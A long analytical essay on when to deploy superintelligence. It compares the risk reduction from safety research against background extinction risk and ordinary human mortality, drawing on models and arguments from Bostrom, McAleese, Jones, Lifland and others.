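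The date when nanotechnology weapons are invented can reverse the model's advice on whether to speed up AI. These weapons account for 5 of the 14 points of non-AI risk in the 2008 survey. If they would come after AI, each year of speed-up removes only about 0.11 points of non-AI risk, and in the example with 20 years of research, speeding up AI raises the risk of extinction instead of lowering it. The 0.11 figure is approximate because it comes from subtracting medians.

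A year of preparation may also be worth more at some times than at others. Beckstead suggested that safety research might achieve more when advanced AI is close, or that AI might be so far off that a year more or less would hardly change how well people prepare. The first possibility seems more relevant now, since researchers can test their methods on highly capable systems.

### A year's delay compared with other inventions

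Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) more clearly favors waiting. It puts the yearly safety gain from delay at 1 percentage point, far more than the 0.003 points of state risk. If state risks were the only other danger, it argues, people could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without adding much risk.

The essay's estimate for other transition risks is far higher, at about 8 percent this century, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. McAleese therefore suggests that speeding up AI might be safer if these risks are higher than AI risk or are rising.

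But whether to wait another year depends on how much risk that year would add and remove, not on which total is larger. Spread evenly, 8 percent a century is about 0.08 percentage points a year, a twelfth of what McAleese expects a year of safety work to remove. Even if the other risks added up to three times the AI risk, waiting would remove more risk than it added. Haste is justified only if a particular dangerous invention is about to arrive and AI is already safe enough to deploy before it.

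A commenter on the essay doubted that AI risk would fall in a straight line. McAleese replied that a growing number of researchers, and research that becomes more relevant as AI advances, could offset diminishing returns. McAleese later added an exponential curve to the essay's graph.

If progress slows over time, as the reader objects, humanity is less safe, but the best wait can be longer. Suppose the other transition risks continue at 0.08 percent a year. If AI risk falls in a straight line by 1 point a year, the planner should still wait 50 years and has a 96 percent chance of success. If AI risk instead falls exponentially, starting at the same 1 point a year (k = 0.02), the best wait is about 128 years and the chance of success is only 87 percent.

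The same reader questioned the assumption that aligned AI would remove all other risk, which McAleese considers true almost by definition. Another reader said that governments whose interests conflict with the AI's might go to war against it, especially if it were only moderately superhuman. Beckstead expected aligned AI to protect against some risks more than others, and thought biological weapons might become much less dangerous while nuclear weapons could still do great damage.

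Superintelligence could also make the other inventions arrive sooner. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to quickly develop advanced nanotechnology and powerful new weapons. Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is that superintelligence would give people power and make dangerous technologies easier to build, whether or not the AI itself goes rogue. So deploying AI first may leave people facing the other inventions almost at once, though with much better help.

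In the first example, suppose the weapon arrives in year 30 and deploying AI beforehand reduces its danger without removing it. Deploying AI first is then better only if it cuts the weapon's 5 percent risk by about half or more. Otherwise, it is better to face the weapon without AI and use the extra years to make AI safer.

### Slowing the dangerous inventions instead

Differential technological development, which slows dangerous inventions and speeds up protective ones, could change the order without reducing the time to prepare. In the example, if the weapon is due in year 20, the best chance of success is 95 percent. If people can postpone the weapon to year 40, they can deploy a much safer AI just before the weapon arrives, and the chance rises to 99.1 percent. If they can't postpone the weapon but can halve its danger, the chance is 97.5 percent.

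McAleese suggests slowing all the risky technologies together, including AI, so that people could delay superintelligence without another dangerous invention arriving in the meantime. This would require everyone able to develop the technologies to hold back. McAleese cites the "unilateralist's curse", in which one overoptimistic group can go ahead even if all the others judge a technology too dangerous. If ten groups could each build it, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will make that mistake.

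An agreement could also break down during a war, or if relations between the major powers got worse. Speeding up protection doesn't need unanimous agreement, because one government or foundation can pay for better respirators or vaccines even if all the others refuse. *Preparing for Launch*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that the United States should accelerate beneficial and defensive technologies. It also argues that AI won't by default neutralise the risks it creates, and that the order in which AI capabilities arrive may matter as much as which ones arrive.

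Researchers could keep using more limited AI tools to design vaccines and detect pathogens while superintelligence is delayed, although some of those tools would also help attackers.

Cheaper computer hardware could also make a long delay more dangerous. McAleese warns that if hardware keeps improving while the leading laboratories delay, many smaller groups may become able to build superintelligence. These groups would be harder to monitor and might have no safety teams. In the timing model, this would slow the fall in q or reverse it. Slowing hardware progress as well would help, but chip manufacturers have strong reasons to resist.

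### The background cost of the delays in 2026

By late 2026 some AI companies were delaying work on their most advanced systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to a passage by Amodei quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

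Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily.

At a background rate of 0.1 percent a year, waiting six weeks adds about 0.01 percentage points of extinction risk, and waiting 90 days adds about 0.025. But a company that postpones one training run doesn't necessarily delay dangerous AI by the same amount, because its other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used an AI Futures Project model to estimate the actual delays.

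| Measure | Estimated delay | Background risk added, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days | Less than 0.001 |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 to 4 weeks | 0.004 to 0.008 |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2 to 5 months | 0.02 to 0.04 |

These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. For each waiting period, the shorter delay is to the full automation of AI research, and the longer delay is to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. A waiting period can cause a delay longer than the period itself because it applies to each new model in turn. Lifland thinks the estimate for the training delay is slightly too low.

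A delay adds little background risk compared with how much the extra time could reduce deployment risk. In the running example, six weeks of safety work lowers a 50 percent deployment risk by about 0.6 percentage points, which is about 50 times the added background risk. If the real delay is only a few days, the reduction is smaller too, unless the company also moves people or computing power to safety work.

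An average rate probably overstates the extinction risk during such short delays. Hardly any of the inventions behind Ord's two broad categories of human-made risk could go from idea to causing extinction within six weeks. For a delay that short, λ should mostly cover dangers that already exist, such as nuclear weapons and pathogens people could make with present tools.

Background extinction risk plays little part in the current dispute about longer delays. Amodei argues that a pause is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and building it safely seems possible. Lifland thinks making the risk from AI very small will take many years and probably an international agreement, since America's lead over China is much shorter than that. They disagree mainly about k and competitors.

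### A ten-year pause in which research speeds up

Dangers other than AI matter more when a delay lasts a decade. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2026 as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the group's view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow its development until the world is ready.

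If the background extinction risk is 0.1 percent a year, waiting ten years adds about 1 percentage point of risk. If deploying AI in 2030 would carry a 10 percent risk, the delay is worthwhile as long as safety work reduces that risk by about 1 percent of its value each year. At the superforecasters' background rate of 0.008 percent a year, waiting ten years adds less than a tenth of a percentage point.

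The problem with this estimate is that other technology keeps advancing in the scenario. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, write that the plan pauses AI development in the mid-2030s at systems that are better, cheaper and faster than top human experts. The economy grows by about 85 percent a year in 2032 and 2033, and governments cap growth at one doubling a year. If the safety problems remain unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

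Such AI could do a great deal of research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of technological development into years or months, and lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the possible dangers. If ten years of the pause brought 50 years of ordinary progress, and the background risk came from inventions rather than the passing of time, the pause would add about 5 percentage points of risk instead of 1. People would also face many of the dangerous inventions before superintelligence arrived, which is the order Bostrom wanted to avoid.

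The same AI could speed up safety research and protection against pathogens, so a pause at this level might still be safer than an earlier one if the protective inventions came first. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo considered misuse of AI by weak groups mostly manageable, except for bioweapons, where attackers may have the advantage over defenders.

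A pause that stopped AI at today's level would avoid much of this acceleration, but it would also give up expert-level AI's help in making superintelligence safe. Even if the two pauses lasted equally long, their background risks could be very different. Bostrom notes in his 2026 paper that existential risk from technologies other than AI "looks set to increase", but leaves it to future work to determine which timing would minimise total existential risk.

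## When the background includes ordinary death

So far, deaths during the wait have not counted against delay as long as humanity survived. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom takes what philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. He counts only people alive now and asks which deployment date would give them the longest lives. For these people, the background hazard is death from any cause. Bostrom assumes they have 40 years left on average, which at a constant death rate means a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. This is about 15 times the highest estimate of background extinction risk in the earlier comparison.

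### Deploying now or never

Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would develop medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If the only choice is between deploying today and never deploying, deployment raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − q) × 1,400 > 40,

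which is true for any deployment risk below 97 percent. If success gave people only 60 more years instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

Bostrom does not consider a 97 percent risk acceptable. He told a reader that the calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise, and that he included it because some opponents of AI had claimed or implied the opposite. The calculation leaves out people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, the differences between old and young, and the option of waiting. He compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without a risky operation but may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon.

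### The best date for people now alive

Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before deployment and m₁ the rate after a success. If deployment happens at time t, the average person alive today can expect to live for another

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − q(t))/m₁

years. The first term is the expected number of years lived before deployment. The second is the chance of living until deployment, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the average remaining life after a success. The best date comes when q has fallen to

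q* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k),

the same threshold as for a technology that removes part of the extinction risk, with death rates in place of extinction rates.

If safety work lowers the deployment risk by 10 percent a year, the threshold is about 19 percent. A planner who counts only a 0.1 percent extinction rate should hold out for about 1 percent. The table compares their best waits. (Bostrom's 10 percent a year corresponds to a k of 0.105, slightly faster than in the earlier examples.)

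| Deployment risk today | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait if only extinction counts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 42 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 44 years |

Each planner's best date is a poor choice by the other's standard. With a 50 percent risk today, deploying after 9.4 years gives people now alive about 910 more years on average, while deploying after 38 years gives them about 565. But the earlier date lowers humanity's chance of success from 95 to 81 percent.

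The background extinction rate, λ, hardly affects the best date for people now alive. Adding an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year to their 2.5 percent death rate brings the date forward by about four months, and adding 1 percent brings it forward by only two and a half years. By contrast, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 percent in Binder's model brings the date forward by 22 years.

By this measure, a war that kills half of humanity is half as bad as extinction, so catastrophes that leave survivors count for much more than they did before. Even so, a 0.25 percent yearly chance of such a war would add only 0.125 percentage points to the yearly death rate. Small refuges would be almost worthless, because they mainly protect against extinction.

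Bostrom also considers how people value their future years. If they discount the future by 3 percent a year, the 9.4-year wait becomes 11.3 years, because the centuries they might gain count for less. If life after success is also twice as good, the wait drops to 6.7 years. Some aversion to risk raises it to 8.4. At this discount rate and rate of safety progress, a planner who cares only about average benefits should still wait if the risk is above 34 percent, however good life would be after success.

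### Whether 2.5 percent is the right death rate

A constant rate of 2.5 percent a year gives the right average remaining life but puts too many of the deaths in the next few years. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the eight billion people alive. The actual rate is lower than 2.5 percent because most people are still far from old age.

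At a constant death rate of 0.8 percent, the threshold would be about 6 percent instead of 19, and with a 50 percent risk today the best wait would be about 20 years. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they get older, so with realistic ages the best date is between 9 and 20 years away. Bostrom's short delays therefore depend partly on a simplification that overstates the risk of dying while waiting.

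### If death rates change before deployment

Bostrom thinks AI just short of superintelligence is more likely to raise the death rate suddenly than to lower it. It could lead to new weapons and wars, and it could also destabilise politics and people's shared understanding of events. Only medical advances could quickly lower the rate by much, since most deaths today come from ageing and disease.

A treatment for ageing, whether from specialised AI or ordinary medical research, would change the calculation. Bostrom considers such a treatment more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away. In the simple model, halving the death rate to 1.25 percent lowers the threshold from 19 to about 10 percent. With a 50 percent risk today, the best wait lengthens from 9.4 to 15.3 years.

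Bostrom calculates the effect of larger changes in the death rate, using a model where safety progress speeds up once researchers have a deployable system to study. The deployment risk then falls at 70 percent a year for about four months, at 25 percent for the next year, at 5 percent for the next five years, and at 2 percent from then on. Bostrom includes risk aversion and assumes that life after success is twice as good. The table shows the best pause if such a system already exists and the death rate changes immediately.

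| Deployment risk today | Death rate stays at 1 in 40 | Falls to 1 in 1,400, 3% discounting | Falls to 1 in 1,400, 1.5% discounting | Doubles to 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 months | 5 months | 1.3 years | 3 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 7 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years | 5.0 years |

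The first and last columns of results use 3 percent discounting. Many of the pauses last 1.3 or 6.3 years because safety progress slows at those points.

A long pause requires both a low death rate and patience. If people stop dying of old age but discount the future by 3 percent a year, impatience replaces mortality as the main reason to hurry. At 1.5 percent, they should wait much longer. At today's death rate, none of these pauses would exceed 6.3 years, even at the lower discount rate. The effect is smaller if deployable AI is ten years away and safety work continues until then. For a 50 percent risk today, the drop in mortality lengthens the pause from 1.3 years to only 1.5 years at 3 percent discounting, and to 6.3 years at 1.5 percent.

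A death rate of 1 in 1,400 equals the rate Bostrom expects after success, so deployment no longer lengthens anyone's life. In the simple model, the threshold would be zero, and people should never deploy. They eventually deploy here only because they expect a better life and don't want to wait forever for it.

Doubling the annual death rate from 2.5 to 5 percent shortens the pauses but doesn't eliminate them. Bostrom calls the effect fairly modest, even though the increase would mean 200 million extra deaths a year, more than three times the current number from all causes.

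One reader complained that Bostrom models safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely an anti-ageing breakthrough is. Bostrom replied without giving a number. He wrote that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which is a reason to pause as late as possible. Better cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would also make delay less harmful. Bostrom thinks there is some chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them.

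### Longer lives in a growth model

Jones's model, which Houlden extended, also shows how much the acceptable risk can depend on whether AI lengthens lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers a single decision about whether to use an AI that might kill everyone at once. If the AI doesn't kill everyone, consumption grows by 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent. The table gives the highest acceptable risk of extinction both if the AI leaves the death rate at 1 percent a year and if it halves that rate. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a higher γ means that extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer.

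| γ | Death rate stays at 1% | Death rate falls to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only about 7 percent, because people who are already rich gain little from more goods. Extra years of life don't lose value this way. Jones describes mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units", since a person dies either way. Halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 26 percent even if the AI didn't speed up growth.

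Unlike Bostrom, Jones counts future generations, but this doesn't necessarily make the planner more cautious. If the AI halves mortality and makes consumption infinite, giving the future much more weight raises the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because every later generation benefits from longer lives. This result depends partly on assuming a constant birth rate, so that fewer deaths lead to permanently faster population growth. Jones gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year and the AI doubles their lifespans. In that case, a planner who adds up everyone's welfare should accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

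These limits apply to a choice between deploying now and never deploying. Suppose, as in the simpler example, that deployment doubles the welfare of each later year, that the background extinction rate is 0.1 percent before and after deployment, and that k is 0.1. If the risk is below 50 percent, deploying today is better than never deploying, but the planner should wait until the risk falls to about 0.5 percent, because a year's delay loses only one year of better lives and a failed deployment loses all of them. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety work can still lower the risk.

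### Leaving out future people

Bostrom's critics object most strongly to his counting only people now alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Haggstrom points out that Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the vast number of people who could live in the future. He accuses Bostrom of publishing an argument for haste that Bostrom can later disown as merely the result of one perspective.

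Bostrom says he is not defending the person-affecting view as correct. He thinks it may deserve some influence alongside other moral views, and that it is useful to work out what each view implies. He considers people's concern for their families but expects the effects roughly to cancel out, since grandparents may want a later date for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. He leaves for a separate analysis of existential risk people's wish that humanity continue, and says that analysis may never get done.

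Even a little concern for future generations justifies a much longer wait before deployment. One reader recalculated the dates for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for those generations. If the risk is 20 percent today and falls by 10 percent a year, people now alive maximize their life expectancy, at 1,120 years, by waiting eight months. If they accepted 1,008 years instead, they could wait 11 years, and the deployment risk would fall from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

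Another objection is that Bostrom's simplest calculation treats a 97 percent chance of extinction as no worse than killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option horrifying, and the first could be worse because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to judge deliberate killing differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected deaths are equal. That explains why the second option seems wrong, but it doesn't explain why extinction should count only as the deaths of people alive at the time.

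### Whether people would accept the gamble

Haggstrom also doubts that people want what the calculation assumes they want. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom recognises that people dislike such gambles. For example, few would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once.

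Bostrom bases the risk aversion in the model on studies of how people value years of life. Someone with that level of risk aversion would refuse the coin flip, but would still take large risks for a much longer life. Without discounting, they would give up a certain 40 years for a gamble with a 93 percent chance of immediate death and a 7 percent chance of living 1,400 years. Nobody has tested whether people's preferences about ordinary lifespans also hold for lives that long.

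Some people think that a life of about 70 years is already full and that more years add little. Bostrom says this view would make the best deployment date much later. He rejects the view because people who hold it may be thinking of the illnesses and losses of old age, which the new medicine would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

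No single deployment date is best for everyone. If the risk is 50 percent today and falls by a tenth each year, someone with ten years left should want deployment in about four months, at a risk of 48 percent. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years, until the risk is 13 percent. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour earlier deployment, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose.

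Haggstrom thinks nobody should deploy superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's people, and criticises the paper for not mentioning consent. When a reader made a similar complaint about the surgery comparison, Bostrom answered that patients make the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but unlike surgery, deploying superintelligence would also endanger people who hadn't agreed to it.

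### Whether deployment would keep being postponed

A rule that counts only the living might seem to put off deployment forever. One reader argued that if the average person always has 40 years left, a planner told to wait three years will get the same answer every year.

This doesn't happen if safety work continues, because the deployment risk is lower each time the planner repeats the calculation. At a 50 percent risk, the wait is 9.4 years. A year later the risk is 45 percent and the wait is 8.4 years. If safety progress stops completely, waiting has no benefit, and the planner should deploy at any risk below 97 percent.

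Repeating the calculation does cause some delay if people age realistically. Newborns keep the average death rate from rising as fast as it does among people alive today, so each new calculation may give a slightly later date. But even if the average death rate stayed at 0.8 percent indefinitely, the planner would deploy after about 20 years.

Bostrom describes two other ways in which postponement could become endless. People might procrastinate, like a swimmer who keeps hesitating to enter cold water. Or the decision might always belong to people who are healthy and not very old, with each group having its own reasons to wait. In the second case, deployment risk would still eventually fall to a level these people accept. Procrastination is harder to rule out, because a planner who always gives special weight to avoiding danger today could keep refusing a risk that seemed acceptable in advance.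 Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.
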